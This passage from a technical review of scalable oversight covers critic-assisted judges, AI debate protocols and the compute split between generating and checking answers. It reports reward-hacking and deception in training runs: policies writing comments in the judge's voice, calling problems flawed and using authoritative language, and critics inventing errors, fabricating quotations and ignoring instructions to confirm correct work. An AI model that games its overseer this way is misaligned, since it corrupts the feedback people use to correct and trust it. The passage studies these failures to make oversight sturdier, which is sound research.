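Telling the judge that an error was present influenced it far more than asking it to check for one, and confident wording had more effect than hedged wording. A developer could therefore have the critic state where to look and what evidence to check, without giving a verdict. Brown and colleagues' note contained no evidence, so a judge that accepts only claims with a witness might resist it better, but they didn't test this. The simple defences they did test reduced harmful reversals but didn't eliminate them, and they also made judges ignore some helpful corrections.

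On four of the five datasets, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success did. The judges were therefore easier to mislead into rejecting good work than into accepting bad work, and a policy can't exploit wrongful rejections.

### The cost of a critic

When the judge is a person, the critic's compute is a minor expense. The critic runs only on the examples that people label, and each of those may take a contractor 50 minutes. The labels then train a reward model, which scores the policy's answers without the critic.

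When the judge is a model, the critic may have to run on every answer. The table continues the earlier example of an 8-billion-parameter policy that writes and trains on 1,000-token answers. Each critique is 500 tokens long, the critic reads the answer only once, and the judge reads everything the critic writes.

| Overseer | Operations per answer | Overseer share |
|---|---|---|
| 8B judge, verdict only | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 20% |
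| 8B critic and 1B judge | 2.7 × 10¹³ | 30% |
| 8B critic and 8B judge | 4.8 × 10¹³ | 43% |
| 24B judge, verdict only | 4.8 × 10¹³ | 43% |
| 8B judge with 2,000 tokens of reasoning | 4.8 × 10¹³ | 43% |
| 8B critic with eight critiques and 8B judge | 16 × 10¹³ | 71% |

Judging with one critique therefore takes three times the compute of a judge that only gives a verdict. If checking a critique is much easier than finding errors, it may be better to pair the critic with a small judge.

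None of these studies compares a judge assisted by a critic with a larger judge at equal compute. McAleese and colleagues came closest, but they compared a trained critic with a larger untrained one, and they measured bugs caught, not the quality of a policy trained with the critic's help. *Critique-RL* compares using a critic with sampling more answers from the policy. Saunders and colleagues made a similar comparison, with results less favourable to critiques. Keeping the best of eight revisions of a model's summary, all made without critiques, may have worked better than using critiques to guide the revision.

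## Debate between copies of the policy before a weaker judge

Training a critic to be helpful requires some outside source of truth, such as tests, planted bugs or human rankings. Debate replaces that source with competition between two copies of the policy. They argue about an answer, a weaker judge decides who won, and the reward is zero-sum.

A judge working alone has to find the policy's mistakes itself, so it may have to grow as the policy grows. In debate, a copy of the policy looks for the mistakes, so the search improves as the policy does. The judge only has to settle the point on which the two sides disagree, which a small model may be able to do. Debate does require compute for a second player as large as the policy.

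### How the game works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a debate in which two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a judge then picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The agents choose their own answers and may agree, so neither has to defend a lie.

In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to this, Bob wins, and the judge doesn't need to weigh everything there is to know about Alaska and Bali.

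A debate can stay short because it follows one line of argument and ignores the rest. Suppose an agent defends a conclusion that took a million steps to reach. It states the intermediate result at the halfway point, and its opponent says which half contains a mistake. They split that half in the same way, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

Irving and colleagues compare this with a result in complexity theory. A judge with limited time can settle any problem whose solutions are quick to check (the class NP). If two agents debate perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem solvable with limited memory, even one that would take exponentially long to work through (the class PSPACE). They call this an analogy because it assumes agents with unlimited compute and a judge that never misjudges a step.

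Whether debate works with people and language models depends on the paper's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In a first test, the judge was an image classifier that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It was right 59.4% of the time on its own and 88.9% of the time when an honest agent and a liar took turns choosing the pixels. The liar had to commit to a false answer in advance, and it did much better without that rule.

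Irving and colleagues expected that a judge could be less capable than the debaters, and that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' ability would limit the result. The theory doesn't determine where that threshold lies for a real judge, which a developer needs to know to choose the judge's size.

### How much compute the honest side needs

If an honest debater needs far more compute than a liar, debate will reward lying. Experiments in which people played an early version of the game ran into this difficulty, called the obfuscated arguments problem. A liar can break an easy question into hard parts, one of which is false, and nobody can tell which one it is.

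Suppose the liar claims that a certain large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The liar divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly check that the number isn't prime, so they know at least one of these claims is false. But to identify a false claim, the honest debater would have to factor the number, and there is no known efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer.

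One solution is to make the first debater write out its whole argument. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the opponent then identifies one step as a mistake, and the judge checks only that step. For an argument of T steps, the honest side needs on the order of T log T operations, even against an opponent with unlimited compute. The number of human judgements stays fixed regardless of the argument's length.

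The honest side therefore needs about as much compute as it takes to make the argument. But a complete argument may be very long, and a person must in principle be able to check every step. The scheme reduces the judge's work but requires the policy to write more.

A fixed number of judgements can still be large. When human judgement is noisy, the judge has to collect many opinions on the disputed step. The number grows with K², where K measures how strongly a small shift in opinions can change the final result. The published protocol requires 192(150K)² log 100 opinions, or about 20 million when K is 1. The proof is about growth rates, and a practical version would surely need far fewer opinions, but the theorem doesn't establish that oversight would take little human effort.

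The judge may not have to read much of the debate either. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show that inspecting log₂(s) + 3 bits of the transcript is enough for any function that a circuit with s logic gates can compute. For a million gates, that is 23 bits. The debaters still have to produce the rest of the transcript.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to avoid both the full written argument and the liar's advantage by giving the two players different jobs. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and the estimator assigns each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The players repeat this on smaller and smaller subclaims until human judgement settles the last one.

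The prover earns reward only for errors it can locate. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which, the estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, so it earns very little by hiding a mistake that neither side can locate.

The paper describes the honest estimator's compute as comparable to its opponent's, but the bound is generous. The estimator may need a number of operations, each of which can call the prover, proportional to

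q · 2³ᑫ · n · d² / η²,

where q is the number of subclaims at each step, n is the size of the question, d is the number of levels and η is the error allowed in the prover's expected reward. With two subclaims per step, q · 2³ᑫ is 128. With four it is 16,384.

The allowed error also has to shrink as the debate gets deeper. An argument has stability ρ if, when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. Guaranteeing correct answers requires η to be proportional to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. With ρ = 4, the paper's value for a vote in which two thirds of studies agree, each further level multiplies the bound by at least 16. An honest prover can also lose if all its available arguments are too unstable.

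These are upper bounds for the worst case. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in an earlier version of the main theorem. Experiments with the protocol have hardly begun. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language-model agents on long texts with checkable answers, using rewards designed to match the theory's assumptions. They describe the outcome as a case of misaligned incentives.

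### What debate added without training

Most experiments before 2026 prompted existing models to debate and measured whether the judge reached better verdicts. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer unopposed.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest early success. Models debated questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. The debaters could quote the story, and a program checked the quotations. The judge was right 75.6% of the time, compared with 92.5% for a judge that had the story. When the researchers made debaters more persuasive by keeping the best of several arguments, the judge became more accurate, but more persuasive consultants, which argue for one answer without an opponent, made it less accurate.

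Part of that benefit came from passing on evidence, which doesn't help a judge that already has all the evidence and can't follow it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate both with judges that lacked the evidence and with judges that had it. Debate beat consultancy on every task when consultants had to argue for a randomly assigned answer. Judges also did better with debate than alone when only the debaters had the text, but the results were mixed on tasks such as maths and coding, where the judge could see everything.

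*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examined why debate succeeds in some cases and fails in others. A model stronger than the judge proposed a solution, and a second copy of that model chose whether to agree or disagree and argued for its choice. The judge saw the problem, the solution and both arguments. The tasks were programming contest problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles about coloured grids. The table gives each model's success at solving the problems alone and the judge's gain over consultancy in macro-F1, which weights right and wrong solutions equally.

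| Debaters | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |

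(The first gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The two small changes could easily be chance.)

Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good. The judges in the successful pairings also checked what the critic said, which the gpt-oss judge often didn't do. In a sample of its correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge had worked through the problem itself in 82% of cases under consultancy and 31% under debate.

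A gap in capability between critic and judge is therefore useful in debate, provided the judge can still check the critic's claims. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, yet only one judge gained more. The study tested just five pairings, so its two conditions are still only a plausible hypothesis. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a follow-up by the same researchers, adds maths problems and suggests that the judge also needs some minimum level of ability.

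The gains came mostly from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions, the kind of error a policy can exploit. The rate of these errors fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the rate at which the judge rejected correct solutions hardly changed.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the successful pairings, debates with and without the later rebuttals led to the same verdict 94 to 99% of the time, so a developer could save compute by leaving the rebuttals out. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant took a similar amount of compute but didn't produce the same gain.

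In the successful pairings, the judges' scores were within 3 points of the critics' own. A developer who trusts such a critic could skip the judge and use the critic's verdict as the reward. Spending compute on a judge is worthwhile mainly when the critic has an incentive to mislead, and the critics in this study had none because the researchers only prompted them.

People may benefit from debate more than small models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. Hearing a single expert argue for one answer brought no such improvement. For weaker language models, debate gave no comparable gain in most settings and sometimes lowered accuracy. The study therefore supports using debate to save people's time more than to save a judge's compute.

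### Training the policy through debate

The 2018 proposal was about training, and debates between prompted models can't show how accurate a judge remains when the policy learns from its verdicts. An early attempt, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), trained debaters on reading questions where the judge again lacked the text. The debaters were assigned sides, so half of them had to argue for a wrong answer. The study could show that judges became more accurate, but not that a policy learned to give better answers.

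Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested that directly in a 2026 study. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was a frozen copy of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The questions resembled those in AIME, an American maths competition, and the judge could solve about 66% of them. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

Each question went through three steps:

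1. The policy reasoned privately and wrote a solution.
2. A copy of the policy read the solution, reasoned privately and wrote a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge read the solution and the critique and decided whether the final answer was correct.

The judge voted eight times, and the policy's reward was the fraction of votes in its favour. If the judge accepted the solution six times, the policy earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both roles used the same weights, which the researchers updated on the results of both. In the baseline, the judge saw the solution without a critique. The researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run where they rewarded correct answers directly.

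| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 45% of the performance gap between the judge alone and true answers. The two-point difference between debate and the baseline is small, and it is based on three baseline runs and four debate runs that had different word limits or prompts. The result for true answers comes from a single run. The paper reports a 99.9% probability that debate was better, but warns that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same question as independent.

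The results after the peak matter more in practice. In the baseline, the judge's reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less reliable. With debate, the verdicts stayed about as reliable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak. Debate is therefore safer for a developer who has no true answers to show when to stop.

The baseline policy learned blatant tricks, such as writing comments in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete. It also declared problems flawed and used authoritative language. The judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Under debate, the policy didn't learn to impersonate anyone, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed.

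These tricks probably spread quickly because they work on almost any question. When the researchers cut the training set to a fifth of its size, a policy trained on true answers did much worse on new questions than on its training questions. The gap in reward was smaller for a policy trained on the judge's verdicts. Skill at persuading the judge carried over to new questions more easily than skill at maths, so a more varied set of questions may not do much to prevent these tricks.

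The researchers also tested debate with a policy prompted to give wrong final answers, and sometimes prompted the critic to mislead the judge as well. Training overrode the policy's instruction, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as without the instruction. With a weakened judge, the misleading critic kept inventing errors and the judge kept accepting them, but the policy's accuracy still improved. This was a mild test because prompted behavior is easy to unlearn, and the researchers left tests of learned deception to later work.

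Results on competition maths may understate how much debate can help a judge. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a flaw in the reasoning doesn't settle that. In theory, a judge only has to check the disputed step, but here it might still have had to solve the problem itself after the critic exposed a bad step. For subjective tasks, the same results could overstate the benefit, because no fact can settle the argument and a persuasive critic may be harder to resist.

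### When the critic exploits the judge

Debate exposes the judge to manipulation by the critic as well as the policy. Without word limits, the critic's outputs grew much longer, and it won on almost every question because the judge favoured long arguments. According to Kenton and colleagues, accuracy then collapsed during training. They attribute the critic's advantage to the order of play, since the critic can adapt its argument to a finished solution, while the policy has to write a solution that will withstand any argument the critic might make.

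The word limits stopped the collapse but not the manipulation. The critic used bold text, capital letters, and demands that the judge reject the solution for a catastrophic flaw. One of its prompts included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, which it often followed early in training but rarely by the end, because its reward depended only on votes against the policy.

The researchers can tolerate some of this because they use only the policy's first answer in deployment. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. But a critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error, so the limit could also keep the judge from learning about the mistakes that matter most.

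A concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss also trained debaters on maths before a weaker judge, with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the policy, but its result was less encouraging. Although the policy's accuracy rose, the critic learned to defeat correct solutions with spurious objections, so exploitation of the judge got worse during training.

Kenton and colleagues think the main difference is task difficulty. The Qwen policy could already solve most of its questions, and judging and criticising the answers was nearly as easy. The Qwen experiment left room for improvement by limiting the policy's reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues' policy had to learn both to solve the problems and to find real errors in solutions. They also used more capable models and updated all the parameters.

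That explanation is reasonable, but the word limits may matter as much. On easy questions most solutions are correct, so a critic rewarded only for rejections has few real errors to report and a strong incentive to invent some. Kenton and colleagues saw their own critic dominate when they removed the limits, even though their questions were harder. They conclude that a critic will exploit the judge unless something restrains it. The two experiments differ mainly in how well the restraints worked.

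Accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse because algorithms like GRPO learn only from differences in reward. Even if a harsh critic lowers every score, the policy can keep improving as long as correct answers lose slightly less often than incorrect ones. But the developer can't assume the judge's verdicts are correct.

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether a critic could learn to give the judge accurate assessments. They froze the policy and trained the critic using the true answers. The critic learned fairly well when rewarded for classifying solutions itself, but slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent or too hard to persuade. In that situation, a better critic can't help much, and the developer may have to improve the judge.

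### An extra round in place of a stronger judge

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Policies exploited the weakened judge faster, with or without a critic. The researchers then let the policy write a rebuttal to the critique before the judge voted.

This weak judge's verdicts stayed most reliable with a rebuttal, less reliable with only a critique, and least reliable with neither. The policy's accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, the weak judge almost matched the accuracy the standard judge reached with only a critique. The rebuttal did not help the standard judge in preliminary runs, which is consistent with the prompted debates, where rebuttals rarely changed a verdict.

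An extra round can therefore make up for some weakness in the judge, but it doesn't necessarily save compute. For example, an 8-billion-parameter policy might write 1,000-token solutions and 500-token critiques and rebuttals, while a 1-billion-parameter judge writes 1,000 tokens for each of eight votes. Cutting each vote to 50 words saves about 1.5 × 10¹³ operations per debate, but generating the rebuttal takes 3.2 × 10¹³ because the policy first has to read the solution and the critique. Training on the rebuttal takes more, so letting the small judge reason is the better use of compute.

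With an 8-billion-parameter judge, shortening the votes would save eight times as much compute, which could offset the compute the rebuttal uses. Extra rounds also make sense when the developer has no way to improve the judge, for instance because it is a person with little time or the only model the developer trusts. Even then, the behaviour in these runs is a concern, because the critic made up quotations and the policy responded with capital letters and accusations.

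### What a debate costs in training

This kind of debate adds no compute in deployment, because the policy produces only its first answer. All of the added compute is used in training, mostly by the critic.

Kenton and colleagues divided each batch at random between the two roles. For about half of the questions, the policy wrote several solutions and the critic wrote one critique of each. For the other half, the policy wrote one solution and the critic wrote several critiques of it. Training on critiques teaches the model to criticise, so only half of the batch directly improved its solutions. They also lowered the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's to keep training stable for both roles. As a result, debate took more steps to reach its peak.

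The table applies the earlier operation counts to this scheme, with the same 8-billion-parameter policy and eight samples per question. The judge again writes 1,000 tokens for each of eight votes, and each critique takes 500 tokens, including its private reasoning. All figures are in units of 10¹³ operations per solution that the policy trains on.

| Set-up | Solutions | Critic | Judge | Total | Overseer share |
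|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B judge alone | 6.4 | 0 | 1.8 | 8.2 | 22% |
| 1B judge with a frozen critic | 6.4 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 10.7 | 40% |
| 1B judge with a trained critic | 6.6 | 10.6 | 3.8 | 21.0 | 69% |
| 8B judge alone | 6.4 | 0 | 14.4 | 20.8 | 69% |

On these assumptions, debate before a small judge takes as much compute as a judge of the policy's size. The lower learning rate would increase the compute debate needs, since the policy probably needs more solutions to learn the same amount. Nobody has compared the two options directly, so it isn't known whether debate would work better than using the larger judge. A developer whose best trusted model is small can't use the larger judge.

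The overseer's share doesn't shrink much when the policy grows either. With an 80-billion-parameter policy and the same 1-billion-parameter judge, the judge's part of the total falls from 18% to 2%, but the critic grows with the policy, so the overseer's share is still 62%.

Training the critic takes up much of that compute, and the evidence conflicts on whether it is necessary. Kenton and colleagues mention an experiment that used best-of-n sampling as a stand-in for debate training. In that experiment, adding a critic improved the policy's accuracy, but optimizing the critic as well added little. If that held in real training, a developer could freeze the critic and halve the compute. In Kenton and colleagues' own preliminary runs, however, debates with a frozen critic did no better than the judge alone, and they concluded that the critic has to train along with the policy.

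Both results could be right. A frozen critic may be enough for light optimization such as best-of-n but fail in a long training run, where the policy can develop new ways to mislead the judge that the critic never learns to point out.

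## Dividing inference compute between generating answers and checking them

After training, a developer can improve the policy's answers only by using more compute on each question. That compute can go to sampling more answers or to checking fewer answers more carefully. Researchers have directly measured the accuracy of several such splits, but no policy in these experiments learned from the checker's verdicts, so the results don't show which split would resist exploitation in training.

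Majority voting is an alternative to checking that needs no overseer. The system samples many answers and returns the most common one. This works only where separate answers can match exactly, so it suits maths problems with a final answer but not essays or programs, which hardly ever match.

### Voting against checking

Singhi and colleagues compared voting and checking at equal compute. The same model wrote the answers and the checks, so they could measure compute in units of one answer. For S answers, with V checks of each and checks λ times as long as an answer, the total is

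S(1 + λV).

Voting has no checks, so it uses S compute. The main experiment used 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition questions. The model was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on checks written by GPT-4o. The system averaged the V verdicts on each answer and returned the answer with the highest average.

With 32 checks per answer, checking needed only a quarter as many answers to match voting, but it used about 16 times as much compute in total, because each answer and its checks took 65 units of compute instead of one. Across all the numbers of checks the researchers tried, checking first matched voting at 8 times the compute. Voting stopped improving at around 128 answers. Checking eventually did 3.8% better than voting's best result, but needed 128 times the compute.

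The pattern held for other models and for AIME, the harder maths competition:

| Model | Problems | Compute to match voting | Best gain over voting | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama, 70B | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ, 32B | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |
| Llama, 8B | AIME 2024 | 16× | Nearly double | 256× |

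The last row shows how much difficulty matters. On a hard problem, the right answer is rarely the most common one, so voting usually misses it however many answers the model writes, while a checker can pick it out even if it appears only once. Within MATH, checking also helped most on the hardest problems, with a relative gain of up to 30%.

The checker's quality mattered as well. Without the fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter Llama needed up to 16 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy. Fine-tuning only has to be done once, so a developer who expects to check many answers should probably fine-tune the checker before adding more checks.

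Singhi and colleagues then looked for the best combination of S and V at each budget C. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the best S grew as C^0.57 and the best V as C^0.39. The exponents were 0.75 and 0.32 for Qwen, and 0.69 and 0.43 for the larger Llama. They advise increasing the number of answers 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of checks.

It would be easy to read this as advice to use most of the compute on answers, but V is the number of checks *per answer*, and every extra answer brings V more checks with it. The overseer share is λV/(1 + λV), which doesn't depend on S at all. For the fine-tuned checkers, λ was 2. One check per answer then takes 67% of the compute, and eight take 94%. (These figures leave out the tokens that the checker reads. Counting them raises the share for one check to 75%.)

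Suppose one check per answer is best at some budget, and the budget then grows a hundredfold. By the fitted exponents, the number of answers grows about 14-fold and the number of checks per answer about sixfold. The overseer's share of the compute rises from 67% to 92%, even though the number of answers grows faster than the number of checks per answer.

### Why an imperfect checker limits further sampling

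More samples make it more likely that at least one answer is right, but the system still has to return that one. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for how often it does. Let p be the chance that a sampled answer is right, τ the chance that the checker accepts a right answer, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The checker accepts a random sample with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). If the system returns one of the accepted answers at random, the chance that it returns a right answer after N samples is

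(τp / s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

The first factor is the fraction of accepted answers that are right. The second is the chance that the checker accepts at least one of the N answers, which approaches 1 as N grows. Sampling more answers doesn't change the first factor, so the product of the two can't exceed it.

The table applies the formula to a checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The policy gets the easier problem right 20% of the time and the harder one 1% of the time.

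| Samples | Easier: a right answer exists | Easier: system returns one | Harder: a right answer exists | Harder: system returns one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 1% | 1% |
| 4 | 59% | 48% | 4% | 3% |
| 16 | 97% | 69% | 15% | 7% |
| 256 | 100% | 69% | 92% | 8% |

On the harder problem, 256 samples almost always include a right answer, but the system rarely returns it because wrong answers are so common. Even a checker that rejects 90% of wrong answers accepts eleven of them for every right one. Halving f, the share of wrong answers the checker accepts, to 5% would raise the ceilings to 82% and 15%. Drawing more samples could not raise them.

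Performance levels off in the same way in real systems. In *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 study of repeated sampling, both voting and selection by a reward model stopped improving at around 100 samples. Using that study's data, Iyengar shows that voting accuracy on MATH plateaued near 43%, even though the samples included a correct answer for 98% of problems.

The formula also explains why an answer accepted after many attempts is more likely to be wrong. If the checker has already rejected dozens of answers, the problem is probably hard, and on hard problems most accepted answers are wrong. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts re-examined maths answers that a checker had accepted, and the proportion of wrong ones rose with the number of attempts needed. Language-model judges underestimated the problem.

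If wrong answers do damage, sampling more answers can do more harm than good. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) assigned a penalty to code that passes its tests but contains a bug. The returns from additional attempts soon diminished and then turned negative, and when the penalty was high enough, it was best to make no attempts at all.

At very small budgets, checking can do harm for the opposite reason. Iyengar analysed an agent that fixes software issues, with a language model as the checker. With one attempt per issue, filtering through the checker lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected correct fixes and there were no other attempts to use instead. The best plan used no checker for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter threshold for four or more.

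### When more checks per answer help

Extra checks raise the ceiling only if they make the checker more selective. As with repeated votes in training, a majority can't correct a mistake that most of the votes share. Iyengar's condition is that nine votes lower the ceiling if they multiply the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers.

When eight language-model judges checked answers, taking nine votes instead of one improved accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but hardly changed it on MATH-500, a subset of MATH. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and the extra votes raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 51% to 53% and of right answers from 93% to 96%. On GPQA, the extra votes cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and the accuracy gain grew from 1.2 points with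 4 answers to choose from per question to 4.8 points with 64.

Each vote in this comparison used as much compute as an answer, so the overseer's share was 50% with one vote per answer and 90% with nine. The table shows how far each plan fell short of the best one in hindsight, averaged over budgets.

| Plan | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per answer | 0.10 points | 2.58 points |
| Nine votes per answer | 1.69 points | 3.84 points |
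| Iyengar's adaptation of Singhi and colleagues' exponents | 0.05 points | 1.20 points |
| Plan based on measured error rates | 0.06 points | 0.02 points |

For the last row, Iyengar estimated the judges' error rates from a small labelled sample and used the formula to choose the split. No fixed share did well on both benchmarks, although the losses on MATH-500 were small for every plan except nine votes.

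As in Wang's maths experiments, stronger policies were harder to check. On a set of coding problems, the standard tests wrongly passed 1.5% of faulty programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Reward models with a fixed acceptance threshold showed a similar effect, but it disappeared when Iyengar reset the threshold for each policy. So a developer who upgrades the policy may not need a larger checker but needs to recalibrate the existing one.

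A developer can also save compute by stopping once an answer is accepted, rather than checking every sample. If the system would otherwise return a random accepted answer, further samples don't help. In Iyengar's coding experiments, stopping early used 5 to 25% less compute for about the same accuracy.

### A task where voting is impossible

*BlenderGym* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests models that edit three-dimensional scenes. The system is given a starting scene and a target image, and edits the program that draws the scene until the scene matches the image. In each round, the generator proposes several edits and the checker compares the resulting images in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. The winner becomes the starting point for the next round.

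The researchers ran the tournament one, three or five times per round, which made checking 33%, 62% or 73% of all calls to the models. Generating and checking calls cost about the same, so these figures are roughly overseer shares. The best share rose with the budget:

| Total calls | Best checking share |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 30 | 33% |
| 30 to 100 | 62% |
| More than 100 | 73% |

This result agrees with Singhi and colleagues' finding that the checker's share should rise with the budget. Their advice looks like the opposite because one paper reports the checker's share of calls, while the other reports the number of checks per answer, which doesn't show the share directly.

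The shares are still quite different. A check in the maths experiments was twice as long as an answer, which raises the share of compute spent on checking. In the scene-editing experiments, a bad choice also carries over into later rounds, so careful checking may become worthwhile sooner than it would for a single final answer. The best checker agreed with people on 66% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and 79% between people, so the checkers had plenty of room to improve.

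However, the evidence is thin, because Gu and colleagues tried only three splits between generating and checking, on 16 tasks of one type and 15 that involved lighting. Heavier checking had a smaller advantage on the lighting tasks. Gu and colleagues suggest that lighting errors are easier to see, so a single comparison is more often right.

### A small generator with a large checker

A developer can also change the split by changing the models. In *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared a small generator and large checker with the reverse pairing, using maths models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The checker scored partial solutions, and the search continued only from the promising ones.

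Which pairing worked better depended on the search method. In beam search, which keeps the highest-scoring partial solutions and drops the rest, the large generator with the small checker was consistently better. In a method that explores separate branches to keep the solutions varied, the small generator with the large checker generally reached higher peak performance, especially on hard problems. A varied search probably gives the checker more good options to find, so a better checker helps more.

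The paper plots these results against the number of samples. Pairings compared at the same number of samples also use nearly the same compute, if each model processes every token once. A 7-billion-parameter generator with a 1.5-billion-parameter checker uses as many operations per token as the reverse pairing, but the overseer share is 18% in the first case and 82% in the second. (The paper's own formula counts a single token per check and leaves out reading, so it greatly understates the compute that large checkers use.) The pairing with the small generator would be faster, since writing takes longer than reading.

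Chen and colleagues compared a small checker used at every step with a large one used at every second step and found, as in the other studies, that the better choice depended on the budget. The large checker did worse at low budgets but reached a higher peak at high ones. With a strong generator, checking less often could also save compute. Scoring every third step reached about 88% on MATH-500 with a quarter of the compute that scoring every step needed to reach 87.5%.

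### A coding study with the opposite result

*Interaction Scaling* (Li and Shi, July 2026) seems to contradict all this. Li and Shi gave Claude Sonnet 4 a budget of 10,000 tokens for each of 15 hard programming tasks. The model wrote a program, a test suite ran it, and the same model, acting as reviewer, turned any failures into a list of defects for the next attempt. The table shows seven of the nine ways they divided the budget.

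| Writing | Running tests | Reviewing | Tasks passed | Average tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 93.3% | 3,101 |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 93.3% | 2,697 |
| 40% | 20% | 40% | 80.0% | 4,388 |
| 33% | 34% | 33% | 66.7% | 4,845 |
| 25% | 25% | 50% | 40.0% | 7,485 |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 6.7% | 9,383 |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 6.7% | 9,383 |

Splits with plenty of room for writing passed 14 of the 15 tasks, and the split with the most reviewing passed only one task. But the last two rows, which both leave little for writing, have the same result even though one gives 80% to reviewing and the other only 10%.

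The percentages were caps on what each part could use, and the cap on writing applied to each call. A 10% cap is 1,000 tokens, but a single attempt at these tasks took about 1,400 tokens on average in another of the paper's experiments, so many programs would not have fit. The successful splits also left more than two thirds of the budget unused, so the caps don't show how the compute was divided. The study shows that a generator needs enough tokens to finish its answer, but not that a developer with more compute should use it on writing.

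The checker was also unusual because the tests gave exact results using almost no compute, and the reviewer only had to interpret them. A developer with tests like these has little reason to use a larger overseer, while one who relies on a fallible model has to spend compute on every improvement in its judgement.

The study also compared two ways of using tests, each with 20,000 tokens per task. Sampling several programs and using the tests to pick the best passed 86.7% of the tasks, while revising the program after each failed test passed all of them. Even a perfect selector can only return a program the model has already written, whereas an error message can lead the model to write a new one. The comparison favors revision, though, because the tests that guided the revisions also graded the final program.

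### What checkers cost in deployed products

Most checkers in deployed products screen for a few kinds of harm and block what they detect, rather than choosing between answers. Most traffic is harmless, so companies can keep the overseer's share of compute far below the levels in the experiments above.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced classifiers that read users' requests and the model's outputs to block jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and increased compute by 23.7%. The overseer therefore used 19% of the new total.

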